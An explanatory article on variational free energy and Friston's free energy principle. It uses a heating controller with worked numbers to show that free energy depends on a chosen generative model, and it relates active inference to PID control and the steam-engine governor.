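# Variational free energy as an as-if cost for regulating systems, and the risk of taking it for a mechanism

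## Regulation, probability models and the free energy principle

Variational free energy is a quantity that Bayesian statisticians use to approximate probability calculations that are too hard to carry out exactly. Since the mid-2000s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his co-workers have also used it to describe brains, then cells, and eventually anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. Their free energy principle is the claim that any such system can be described as minimising variational free energy, as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory inputs and acting to make those inputs less surprising. Critics reply that this only redescribes the system's behaviour. The dispute is easiest to follow in a simple system such as a household heating controller.

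### A controller that holds a reading near 20 °C

A sensor on the wall of a room measures the temperature. A circuit compares the reading with a fixed set point of 20 °C and sends the heater more power when the reading is below the set point and less when it is above. The room leaks heat to the outdoors, so the reading drifts down whenever the heater idles. The circuit keeps the reading near 20 °C.

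The room's temperature affects the circuit only through the sensor, which is imperfect. A draught or a patch of sunlight can push the reading a degree away from the temperature of the air in the middle of the room. In the free energy literature, the reading is the observation and the room's temperature is a hidden state, meaning a state of the surroundings that causes observations but is not itself an observation.

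A regulator is a system that keeps some variable, in itself or in its surroundings, within a specified range. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea exact. It treats the agent (here the controller) and its environment as two coupled systems, and defines a good set, the joint states in which regulation counts as successful. The paper's example is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one collection of joint states that the coupled system never leaves once it starts there. A controller can therefore qualify even if it would fail in a room that starts out frozen. Because the good set consists of joint states, the definition also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature.

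An observer supplies the good set. An engineer writes it into a specification, or a biologist proposes it as a hypothesis about what evolution favoured. The wiring contains the set point, but nothing in it marks 19 °C as good and 18 °C as bad. The definition also contains no probabilities. The circuit turns one number, the reading, into another, the heater's power, so anyone who wants to describe the controller as making inferences has to supply a probability model.

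### A probability model of the room

Write x for the room's temperature and y for the reading, both in degrees Celsius, and N(m, v) for the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean m and variance v. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations. One usually builds it from two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

The factor p(x) is the prior, which gives the probability of each room temperature before any reading comes in. The factor p(y | x) is the likelihood, which gives the probability of each reading if the room has temperature x. (For continuous quantities like these, "probability" is short for probability density.) The model for the heating controller is:

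- prior: p(x) = N(20, 1)
- likelihood: p(y | x) = N(x, 1)

In words, the room is usually within a degree or so of 20 °C, and the sensor is usually within a degree or so of the room. The modeller chose these numbers, and only the 20 corresponds to anything in the circuit. The prior's mean is deliberately equal to the set point, because the expectations in such a model in effect double as the system's desires. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a mathematical review, explains this dual role.

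Once a reading arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of each room temperature in the light of that reading:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

For the heating model, this is N((20 + y)/2, 1/2), so a reading of 22 °C gives N(21, 1/2). The prior and the sensor are equally reliable, so the best estimate is halfway between the prior mean and the reading, and its variance is half that of either alone.

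The denominator, p(y), is the overall probability of the reading, averaged over every temperature the room might have:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x) dx

Here it equals N(20, 2), since the two variances add. Its negative logarithm is the surprisal of the reading:

surprisal of y = −ln p(y) = (y − 20)²/4 + ½ ln(4π)

Surprisal is large when the model makes an observation improbable. Buckley and colleagues prefer the word to the more common "surprise" because the quantity has nothing to do with feeling surprised. Readings of 20 °C, 22 °C and 24 °C have surprisals of about 1.27, 2.27 and 5.27. Only the differences matter much, because measuring in Fahrenheit would shift the absolute values. A controller that holds its readings near 20 °C therefore keeps their surprisal low, but only under this model. If the prior's mean is moved to 15 °C, the same reading of 20 °C has a surprisal of about 7.5, though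 nothing in the room or the circuit has changed.

In the heating example anyone can work out p(y) with a pencil. With many interacting hidden states the integral, or the sum that replaces it when states are discrete, is often out of reach; Buckley and colleagues point out that the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of states. Without p(y) there is no exact posterior either. The way round is to try out some simpler distribution q(x) in the posterior's place, and for that one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

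D(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] dx

The divergence of q from p is the average, over temperatures drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each temperature's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. After a reading of 22 °C, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is about 0.60, while that of the prior from the posterior is about 1.15.

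### From a theory of the brain to a theory of things

The free energy principle draws on older ideas. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is a kind of inference from sensory data to their causes. The physicist Richard Feynman introduced variational free energy to avoid computing intractable integrals, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues later used a version of it in machine learning.

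Friston's first concern was the cerebral cortex. *A theory of cortical responses* (2005) treats perception and learning as solving the same problem at two speeds. Neural activity changes to lower the free energy that a stimulus induces, and the connections between neurons change to lower the average free energy over all the stimuli the brain encounters. Friston drew anatomical and physiological predictions from this, which recordings could support or contradict. For instance, cortical areas should form a hierarchy with connections running in both directions, and responses that encode prediction error should weaken with perceptual learning.

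The argument later drew on a second source, the conditions for staying alive. An organism can survive in only a few of the states that physics allows. Buckley and colleagues use the example of a fish, which is typically in water and dies if it stays out for long. Being out of water is a high-surprisal event for a fish, and fish that persist must keep such events rare. According to this reasoning, an organism cannot evaluate surprisal directly, but it can evaluate free energy, which depends only on its sensory input and its model and is never lower than surprisal. Keeping free energy low is therefore a workable substitute for keeping surprisal low.

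On this argument, living systems must minimise free energy because systems that fail to do so cannot go on existing. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed it, proposing that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". This extended the claim to any randomly fluctuating system that has stable long-run statistics and a Markov blanket, meaning a statistical boundary between its inside and its outside. The brain became just one example. The words "appear to" also weakened the claim, since a system that appears to minimise something may not be doing so in any further sense.

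*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) attempts, half in jest, a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. It sets out a "Bayesian mechanics" alongside quantum, statistical and classical mechanics. The mathematics is supposed to let us interpret a thing's internal states as making inferences about what lies outside it.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that the yearly number of papers on the principle roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017 and again by 2020. The literature now extends to product design. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) assumes that the dynamics of a system that maintains its structure "can be modeled as if they minimize" variational free energy, which is among the most cautious wordings of the principle.

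### Quantity, principle and process theory

The term "free energy" has come to refer to a mathematical quantity, a principle about a very wide class of systems, and a family of hypotheses about how particular systems work. Readers can easily take support for one of these as support for another.

Variational free energy is a mathematical quantity defined for a generative model, an observation and a trial distribution q over hidden states. It equals the surprisal of the observation plus the divergence of q from the exact posterior. It is not the free energy of thermodynamics. Buckley and colleagues stress that it cannot be measured directly in a brain, because its value depends on interpreting brain variables as encoding probability distributions. Machine-learning engineers routinely maximise its negative, which they call the evidence lower bound, without committing themselves to any claim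 about organisms.

The free energy principle uses that quantity to make a claim about every system that persists and has a suitable boundary. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present it as an answer to "if things exist, what must they do?" They call it almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist compute a ball's path once the details of the case are specified, but does not tell anyone how to throw the ball. They say the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement. Researchers get a falsifiable theory when they commit to a specific generative model for a specific system.

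A process theory is a testable hypothesis about how a particular system carries out inference. Predictive coding is the best-known one for the brain. In this account, higher brain regions send predictions to lower regions, which send back the difference between the prediction and the input. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, a review from January 2026, gives the simplest form of the update, in which the change in the current estimate equals a learning rate times the prediction error. On its own, that rule would move an estimate of the room's temperature until it matched the reading. The one-variable model of Buckley and colleagues, which has the same form as the heating model, adds a second error, the gap between the estimate and the prior's mean. With a reading of 22 °C, the two errors balance at 21 °C, which is the posterior mean.

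If a brain works like this, some of its neurons carry estimates and others carry errors, and experimenters can look for them. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) describes how a network of very simple elements could perform the computation. This makes it plausible that neurons perform it, but doesn't establish that they do.

Predictive coding could be right even if the free energy principle were wrong. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published their predictive coding model of the visual cortex in 1999, and Bogacz presents Friston's framework as an extension of it. Aguilera and colleagues list predictive coding among the theories that the principle inspired, but they hold that such theories do not depend entirely on the principle's mathematical core, even though they draw much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it. Predictive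 coding can also lend rhetorical support to the principle, but evidence for prediction errors in the visual cortex does not strengthen the principle's claim about every persisting thing.

Active inference is harder to classify. In active inference, a system can lower free energy by acting as well as by revising its estimates. Acting changes the observation to fit the model, as when a heater brings a low reading back up. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* treats active inference as a corollary of the principle. Psychologists use it as a hypothesis about how people choose, which makes it a process theory, and engineers use it as a recipe.

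*One Agent per Zone* (2026) applies the recipe to heating and ventilation. Its controllers hold an explicit generative model, with stored probabilities for each observation given the hidden state, for each next state given the current state and the action, and for the outcomes the controller should seek. The hidden states can include temperature and whether anyone is in the room. At every time step the program computes a posterior over the hidden states, then scores each candidate course of action by its expected free energy. This quantity is related to variational free energy but concerns future outcomes, and scoring by it favours actions likely to produce preferred outcomes and to reduce uncertainty about the hidden states.

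Such a controller and the plain circuit with its set point of 20 °C may both keep a room comfortable. An engineer can find the generative model and the posteriors among the controller's stored numbers, and can change the heating by changing them. The plain circuit has only a comparison and a heater. Yet the model with prior N(20, 1) and likelihood N(x, 1) assigns a surprisal to each of the circuit's readings, and the circuit's ordinary behaviour keeps that surprisal low. What, then, do we learn about a regulator when we can describe it as minimising free energy?

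## What variational free energy is

The answer depends on what free energy is, and the definition is short. It requires a generative model p(x, y), an observation y and a trial distribution q(x) over the hidden states, which the literature calls the variational density. Variational free energy is then an average over values of x drawn from q:

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x, y)]

For the heating controller, one would draw many room temperatures x from q, compute log q(x) − log p(x, y) for each, where y is the actual reading, and average the results. This requires only q, which someone has chosen, and p(x, y), which is the prior times the likelihood, so the troublesome quantity p(y) is not needed.

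### Two decompositions

The product rule of probability gives two ways to split up p(x, y), and each leads to a useful way of reading F. Writing p(x, y) as p(x | y) p(y) gives:

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x | y) − ln p(y)]

Since p(y) does not depend on x, averaging over x leaves it unchanged, and it can move outside the average:

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x | y)] − ln p(y)

The average that remains is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the exact posterior, so:

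F = D(q ‖ p(x | y)) − ln p(y) = divergence from the posterior + surprisal

Because a divergence is never negative, F is never less than surprisal, and it equals surprisal only when q is the exact posterior. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) derive the same bound from Jensen's inequality. They write p(y) as the average under q of the ratio p(x, y)/q(x). The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so ln p(y) is at least −F.

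Writing p(x, y) as p(y | x) p(x) instead gives:

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x) − ln p(y | x)]

F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x)] − E_q[ln p(y | x)]

F = D(q ‖ p(x)) − E_q[ln p(y | x)] = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far q has moved from the prior. Accuracy is the log density that the likelihood gives to the actual reading, averaged over room temperatures drawn from q. A q with low F explains the reading well without moving further from the prior than necessary. People usually compute F in this form because it contains only distributions they already have. The labels vary a little between papers. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, includes the minus sign in "accuracy", so a smaller value is better.

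### A reading of 16 °C

Suppose the reading drops to 16 °C. Under the model from the previous section, with prior N(20, 1) and likelihood N(x, 1), the surprisal of this reading is 5.27 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The exact posterior is N(18, 0.5).

Setting q = N(20, 0.5) amounts to ignoring the cold reading. Complexity is 0.10 because q is close to the prior, but accuracy is −9.17, so F is 9.27. Moving q to the posterior raises complexity to 2.10 but improves accuracy to −3.17, so F falls to 5.27. No other q gives a lower F while the reading stays at 16 °C.

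The heater can lower it further. If heating brings the reading up to 20 °C and q moves to the new posterior, N(20, 0.5), F falls to 1.27. It matters here that q follows, as the third row of the table shows:

| Reading | q | Surprisal | Divergence from posterior | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C | N(20, 0.5) | 5.27 | 4.00 | 0.10 | −9.17 | 9.27 |
| 16 °C | N(18, 0.5) | 5.27 | 0 | 2.10 | −3.17 | 5.27 |
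| 20 °C | N(18, 0.5) | 1.27 | 4.00 | 2.10 | −3.17 | 5.27 |
| 20 °C | N(20, 0.5) | 1.27 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.17 | 1.27 |

If the reading rises to 20 °C while q stays at N(18, 0.5), surprisal drops by four nats but F does not change, because the error in q grows by the same amount. Conversely, F falls by four nats between the top two rows although surprisal stays the same. With the model held fixed, changing q can only close the gap between F and surprisal, and lowering surprisal itself requires a change in the observation.

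For any q with variance 0.5 and mean m, the whole table comes from one formula:

F = (y − 20)²/4 + ½ ln(4π) + (m − (20 + y)/2)²

The first two terms are the surprisal of the reading, and the last is the divergence from the posterior. F does not include the actual temperature of the room. If someone warmed the sensor with a hand until it read 20 °C, F would fall by the same amount as if the heater had warmed the room.

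One can also lower surprisal by changing the numbers in the model, which is how Friston's theory of the cortex treats learning.

### Why statisticians want the bound

Statisticians use F when the posterior and the surprisal are hard to calculate exactly. Both are easy to calculate for the heating model, so F isn't needed there. In harder cases, statisticians choose a manageable family of distributions, search it for the member with the lowest F, and use that member in place of the posterior. Surprisal is constant during this search, so lowering F brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount, even though the posterior is unknown.

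However, the family may not contain the posterior. Suppose we allow only distributions with variance 1 in the heating example. The best of them is N(18, 1), which has the right mean but is too spread out. The lowest F in the family is therefore 5.42, which is 0.15 above surprisal.

A common restriction in larger problems is the mean-field approximation, which treats groups of hidden states as independent under q. The standard procedure, as Kenny describes it, updates the distribution for one group while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next. No update raises F, although the procedure can get stuck at a local minimum. The update formulas do not require evaluating F, and Kenny recommends tracking it mainly to catch programming errors. So a system can reliably lower F without ever computing it.

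Another shortcut is to replace q with a spike at a single value μ and minimise −ln p(μ, y), as in the standard derivation of predictive coding summarised by Kataoka and Doya (2026) in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*. F is infinite for a spike over a continuous variable, but the derivation leaves out the infinite term. This doesn't change the best μ, because the term is the same for every μ. However, the remaining quantity may be lower than surprisal, so it is no longer a bound. In the heating example, its minimum is 5.84, above the surprisal of 5.27, but it would be below the surprisal if the posterior's standard deviation were less than about 0.4 °C.

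The minimum of F is also a useful estimate of surprisal, which measures how badly a model predicted the data. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial celebrating Friston's work, treats the difference in F between two models as a test statistic for choosing between them. Researchers use it this way in dynamic causal modelling, a method for inferring from brain scans how different regions influence one another. The comparison depends on how tightly F bounds surprisal for each model. If q fits the posterior more closely under one model than the other, part of the difference in F comes from the approximation rather than the data.

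Other measures could do the same job as F. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes F as one error measure among many, comparable to the squared difference between two numbers, and says that one could design others with the same minimum. It also notes that simple versions of several well-known algorithms existed before anyone wrote them as free energy minimisation. Rewriting them that way often led to improved versions, but it did not change what the original algorithms did.

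### F needs a model and a q

F is a functional, meaning its input is a whole function, here the distribution q. It also depends on the generative model p and the observation. A heating controller therefore has no defined free energy until someone specifies p and q.

Two people with good thermometers will agree about the temperature of a room, apart from a conversion of units, but two people with different generative models can disagree about whether F went up or down. Suppose the heater raises the reading from 16 °C to 20 °C, with q equal to the posterior throughout. Under the model with prior N(20, 1), F falls from 5.27 to 1.27. If only the prior is changed, to N(15, 1), F rises from 1.52 to 7.52. Nothing in the room determines which model to use. One can argue that the first is better because its mean matches the set point, but that is an argument about how to model the circuit, and measuring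 the circuit's voltages could not replace it.

The choice of q is just as open when the system contains no obvious candidate. Friston and colleagues stipulate that q is the exact distribution of the states outside a system given its sensory states, and label it with the system's most likely internal state. The divergence is then zero by construction, so F equals surprisal. As Friston and colleagues observe, this is very different from how statisticians use F. In ordinary variational inference, the divergence is the only part of F that changes as q improves.

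### The free energy of thermodynamics

Helmholtz, the early proponent of perception as inference, also introduced the free energy of thermodynamics, but according to Gottwald and Braun he never connected the two. His free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work at a constant temperature and volume:

Helmholtz free energy = E − TS

Here E is the system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. If all the molecules in a box move to the left, they can drive a turbine. If they have the same kinetic energy but move in random directions, only some of that energy can drive it.

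Variational free energy has the same form. Expanding the definition gives:

F = E_q[−ln p(x, y)] − H[q]

H[q] is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is, and the average of −ln p(x, y) takes the place of the energy. For the reading of 16 °C with q at the posterior, the energy term is 6.34 and the entropy is 1.07, so the free energy is again 6.34 − 1.07 = 5.27.

Without extra assumptions, the likeness ends there. Helmholtz's E is measured in joules and belongs to the physical system, whereas −ln p(x, y) is the negative logarithm of a probability in somebody's model. Warming a church hall by four degrees takes far more fuel than warming a cupboard by four degrees, but F falls by the same four nats in both cases. The entropies also differ. Friston and colleagues point out that H[q] concerns states outside the system, and that minimising F increases H[q] while usually reducing the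 entropy of the states inside. In the 2019 paper on "things", Friston adds that thermodynamic free energy is a property of a whole ensemble of particles, while variational free energy is a property of a single particle.

Friston also proposes that a particle's variational free energy is proportional to a thermodynamic potential once the ensemble has reached a steady state. Kenny, who thinks Friston's early papers often confused readers by conflating the two quantities, works out what a link between them would require for a population of neurons. Suppose that at thermal equilibrium the neurons' microstates (the complete physical details of their condition) would follow a probability distribution p, fixed by their physical energy. Sensory stimulation holds some of the microstates at particular values and keeps the population away from equilibrium, so the microstates follow a different distribution,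 q. The divergence of q from p is, in suitable units, the free energy the population would give off as heat if it relaxed to equilibrium. It also has exactly the form of a variational free energy, with the stimulated microstates as the observation.

Kenny calls these ideas speculative. They require the generative model to be the neurons' own equilibrium distribution, and q to be the distribution that their microstates really follow. Even then, the "hidden states" are inside the neurons. To say that the neurons infer something about a room, one would still have to show that their equilibrium statistics match a model of the room. The heating model meets none of these conditions, because its prior and likelihood came from a modeller and not from the physics of the circuit.

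### Expected free energy

F needs an observation, so it cannot score a plan whose results have not come in yet. Parr and colleagues give this as the reason for introducing expected free energy, usually written G, which averages over the observations that a plan is likely to produce. In the version that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examine, the score of a plan is approximately:

G = −(expected log preference for the observations) − (expected information gain)

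The preferences are a probability distribution that assigns high probability to desirable observations. The information gain is the average divergence between what the agent would believe after the new observation and what it would predict beforehand. Lower scores are better, and information gain lowers the score, so checking a more precise thermometer might be worthwhile before choosing how much to heat a room.

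Millidge and colleagues argue that G, despite its name, is not simply the value of F one should expect in the future. When they extend F to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, minimising the resulting quantity discourages gathering information. This makes sense because the complexity term penalises moving q away from the prior. G is their quantity minus the expected information gain, so the drive to explore comes from that extra term and doesn't follow from minimising free energy over time.

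Kenny reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The usual derivation of G from F relies on two approximations, one of which treats beliefs about future hidden states as if future observations would not change them. Taken literally, this approximation would set the information gain to zero, which would remove the term people value G for.

Expected free energy also has no agreed definition. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares four formulas from the literature and looks for a single starting point that would justify them all. One candidate yields all four, but it has no rigorous justification and limits which preferences an agent can have. Another is justified but yields only two. F, by contrast, has one definition, and every other way of writing it follows from that definition.

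Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that minimising an F-like quantity can reproduce planning with G if the generative model includes additional factors called epistemic priors. They tested this in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that showed which arm it was. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 trials. With the ordinary F and a preference for the reward, it never visited the cue and chose the correct arm 48% of the time.

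So the result depends on the added factors, which are odd priors because their values change with q. Gottwald and Braun objected to an earlier formulation on these grounds. In ordinary variational inference, q moves towards a fixed target. If the target shifts whenever q does, it is unclear what the minimisation achieves. The objection seems to apply here too.

The objection is to the claim that planning with G is just more free energy minimisation, and it leaves open whether G is a good way to plan. The latest results on that question are encouraging. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes an agent that learns how its environment works from scratch and plans with F plus explicit correction terms. By its tenth attempt at swinging up a pendulum, the agent kept it upright 75% of the time. Without the information-seeking terms, the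 same agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth attempt, although an agent acting at random reached it.

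## A free energy for a system that regulates its observations

So far we have taken the heating controller's generative model as given. Someone studying a regulator usually starts with less, perhaps only a rough idea of which readings count as good or bad. That is enough to build a generative model, a free energy and a rule for choosing actions that lower the free energy. The steps are short, but several require choices that the properties of the regulator don't determine.

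### From a cost to a probability

Let C(y) be a cost, a number that says how bad each reading is. To turn it into a probability density, give the cheap readings high probability and the expensive ones low probability:

p(y) = exp(−C(y)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−C(y)) dy

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm gets the cost back, plus a constant:

surprisal of y = C(y) + ln Z

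Under this model, keeping surprisal low is the same as keeping the cost low. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* converts in the other direction, treating the negative logarithm of a plan's prior probability as a cost.

A quadratic cost gives a normal distribution. If C(y) = (y − 20)²/4, then Z = √(4π) and p(y) is N(20, 2), which is the distribution of readings in the heating model. More generally, (y − 20)²/(2v) gives N(20, v). Doubling every cost leaves the ranking of the readings unchanged but turns N(20, 2) into N(20, 1), so the goal of keeping the reading near 20 °C does not determine a variance.

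A regulator may instead have a band of acceptable readings. Suppose the cost is zero from 19 °C to 25 °C and infinite elsewhere. Then exp(−C) is 1 inside the band and 0 outside, so Z is 6, the width of the band. Every reading inside the band has a surprisal of ln 6, about 1.79, and every reading outside has infinite surprisal.

The conversion fails when Z is infinite, because no constant can then make exp(−C) integrate to one. This happens if the cost penalises cold but not heat, since exp(−C) then equals 1 for every reading above some threshold. It also happens if the cost rises too slowly, as ln(1 + |y − 20|) does, although doubling that cost makes Z finite.

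One remedy is to restrict the readings to a finite range, such as −40 °C to 60 °C, which may be all the sensor can register. The choice of range changes ln Z but not which readings are better. A controller that only follows the slope of the cost never uses Z, so it can work even when Z is infinite. However, p(y) then does not exist, so there is no surprisal for F to bound.

### Adding a room and a sensor

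A distribution over readings contains no hidden state, so there is nothing to infer yet. To add a hidden state x, we need a prior p(x) and a likelihood p(y | x) that together give the desired p(y). With a prior N(20, v1) and a likelihood N(x, v2), the readings follow N(20, v1 + v2). The two variances must sum to 2 to match the quadratic cost above.

Many pairs work. With variances (1, 1), the room and the sensor are equally variable. With (0.1, 1.9), the room hardly varies and the sensor is poor, and with (1.9, 0.1), the room varies a lot and the sensor is good. An observer could measure the sensor's real noise and use that for v2. But if the measured variance were 3, no prior would work, and the observer would have to rescale the cost.

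The flat band causes a different problem because normally distributed sensor noise gives every reading some probability, so no reading can have infinite surprisal. We can instead apply the band to the room temperature, with a prior that is uniform from 19 °C to 25 °C and a sensor variance of 1. Readings of 22 °C, 19 °C and 18 °C then have surprisals of about 1.79, 2.48 and 3.63. The original cost was the same everywhere inside the band, but surprisal is now lowest in the middle.

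### Letting the estimate and the heater both lower F

For the normal model, let q be N(m, s), so that m is the estimate of the room's temperature. Free energy then depends on m and y as follows:

F = (m − 20)²/(2·v1) + (y − m)²/(2·v2) + terms without m or y

The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the prior's mean, and the second grows as it moves away from the reading. Setting the slope of F with respect to m to zero gives the best estimate:

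m = (20·v2 + y·v1) / (v1 + v2)

This is a weighted average, which stays closer to the reading when the sensor is more reliable.

The heater's power, a, does not appear in F at all. It can change F only by changing the reading. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) makes the same point about muscles, where action can lower free energy only by altering sensory signals. Suppose that extra power raises the reading by a fixed amount per unit, and let k combine that amount with the speed at which the controller adjusts the power. Moving a down the slope of F gives:

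da/dt = −k(y − m)/v2

If q always stays at its optimum, y − m equals v2(y − 20)/(v1 + v2), and the rule becomes:

da/dt = −k(y − 20)/(v1 + v2)

The power rises while the reading is below 20 °C, falls while it is above, and stays constant only at 20 °C. The power therefore depends on the error accumulated over time, an arrangement engineers call integral control. The heating circuit fits this description if "more power" means that the power keeps rising while the reading is low. Integral control copes well with lasting disturbances. If someone leaves a window open, the power rises until the reading is back at 20 °C and then stays at the higher level, even though the model doesn't include a window.

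The estimate m had to drop out of the final rule, because F equals surprisal when q is the exact posterior, and surprisal is the cost plus a constant. An engineer could have skipped the probabilities and got the same controller by writing da/dt = −k·dC/dy with a suitable k.

The derivation also depended on more power raising the reading, a fact that is in neither the cost nor the generative model. The same circuit connected to a cooling unit would drive the reading away from 20 °C and raise F.

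Not every cost yields a usable rule. For the sharp-edged band, the slope is zero inside and undefined outside, so a controller that follows slopes gets no guidance at 17 °C. The smoothed version has a slope that leads to 22 °C.

### Different variances, same heater

The variances and k affect the heater's behaviour only through the ratio k/(v1 + v2). All the controllers in the table have a ratio of 0.5, and the last three columns show what happens at a reading of 16 °C.

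| k | Prior variance v1 | Sensor variance v2 | Rise in power per minute | q | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | N(18, 0.5) | 5.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | N(19, 0.75) | 3.61 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | N(17, 0.75) | 3.61 |

The heater does the same thing in every row, at 16 °C and at every other reading, but the "believed" room temperature is 18 °C, 19 °C or 17 °C, depending on the row. Someone who watched the readings and the heater for years could work out the target of 20 °C and the ratio of 0.5, but not whether the controller "trusts" its sensor, because nothing it does depends on that.

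An observer can learn a little more if the estimate takes time to move. Suppose the reading has been at 20 °C for a while and someone then holds the sensor at 16 °C. The estimate starts at 20 °C, so the power at first rises at a rate of 4k/v2, and the rate settles to 2 as the estimate catches up. The initial rates for the three rows are 4, about 2.7 and 8. Anyone who knew the controller had this form could calculate the ratio of v1 to v2 from the initial rate.

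Even then, the variances themselves would remain unknown, because doubling both of them, along with k and the speed at which the estimate moves, doesn't change the heater's behaviour. An electrician could also produce the same burst with a simple filter, without intending any part of the circuit to be an estimate. So behaviour can narrow down the beliefs in a model of this kind only if we already assume that the model applies.

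### PID controllers

Integral control is one part of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) report that more than 90% of industrial controllers are of this type or omit only the derivative term. Their paper, *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derives the whole PID controller from free energy.

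Their model treats the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration as separate observations, each with its own variance. It also assumes that the hidden state rushes back to the target so quickly that the estimate sits at the target, whatever the sensor registers. In the heating model, this would amount to shrinking v1 to zero. For a constant target of 20 °C, the rule for action is:

da/dt = (20 − y)/u0 − (1/u1)·dy/dt − (1/u2)·d²y/dt²

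Here u0, u1 and u2 are the variances of the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration. Integrating the rule over time turns the first term into the integral part of a PID controller, the second into the proportional part and the third into the derivative part. The gain, or strength, of each part is therefore the inverse of a variance, also called a "precision". *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), a survey, likewise finds that an active inference controller becomes one with proportional and integral terms when a rate constant in the model goes to infinity.

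Baltieri and Buckley tested the controller in a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h. After 150 seconds they added an outside force, such as wind, and the car soon returned to its target speed, although the controller's model did not include that force. Any decent PID controller would do the same, so the result mainly confirms that the derivation works.

Their second result is more useful. The gains of a PID controller are known to be hard to choose in practice, but if gains are precisions, the controller can adjust them by lowering F. In simulations of 20 cars, this adjustment reduced the total error after a disturbance, but it also increased sensitivity to noise, which made the speed and acceleration fluctuate more. The model also lets the car's response speed to a new target be set independently of its response to wind. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, similarly suggests that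 the equivalence reveals the hidden assumptions of PID control and helps engineers extend it.

Baltieri and Buckley choose these precisions rather than measuring them from the sensors. They set them low partly so that the prior outweighs the readings, and they also interpret the low values as an expectation of large outside disturbances. One number therefore represents the sensor's noise, the strength of the controller's "desires" and the likelihood of a disturbance such as a gust of wind. They add that any optimality criterion can be recast as a prior, citing a theorem from decision theory. With the simple conversion used here, that holds only if Z is finite, and the choice of prior also depends on the assumed loss.

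The model does not have to be accurate either. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) describes an agent that must bring a block to rest at a particular point on a frictionless surface. The agent's generative model includes a spring that pulls the block towards that point and a damper that slows it down. Neither exists, but the agent brings the block to rest at the right place by acting to make the model's predictions come true.

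The comparison was a standard design that estimates the block's position as accurately as possible and then acts on the estimate. It worked well until the researchers added a force missing from its model, which made its estimates inaccurate and let the block drift away from the target. The active inference agent coped with unknown forces through a mechanism that Baltieri and Buckley show is equivalent to integral control, the kind of mechanism they say the standard design lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence for integral control, but much weaker evidence that minimising free energy has any further advantage.

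### The steam-engine governor

In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a steam engine's governor to question whether cognition must involve computing with internal representations. The governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, attached to a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. This keeps the engine's speed roughly constant, though no part of the device calculates anything.

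Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give this device a generative model. The observation is the angle of the arms, and the hidden state is a noise-free version of that angle, which returns to a target angle at some rate. They simplify F for this model by replacing q with a single best estimate, then update both the estimate and the action by gradient descent on F.

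They then make two assumptions to recover the engineers' equation. First, they assume that the hidden state returns to its target very quickly, which keeps the estimate at the target, as in the PID derivation. Second, they match the remaining constants to the physics by setting the precision of the angle "measurement" to a constant of the governor divided by the moment of inertia of the engine's flywheel, and the learning rate for action to 1. The result is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes when the governor is close to equilibrium.

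Because of that choice of constants, a governor on an engine with a heavier flywheel counts as less certain about the angle of its arms, when in fact the heavier wheel is just harder to speed up or slow down. A learning rate of 2 with half the precision would have given the same equation, just as different values of k and the variances gave the same heater. The paper also notes that one could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

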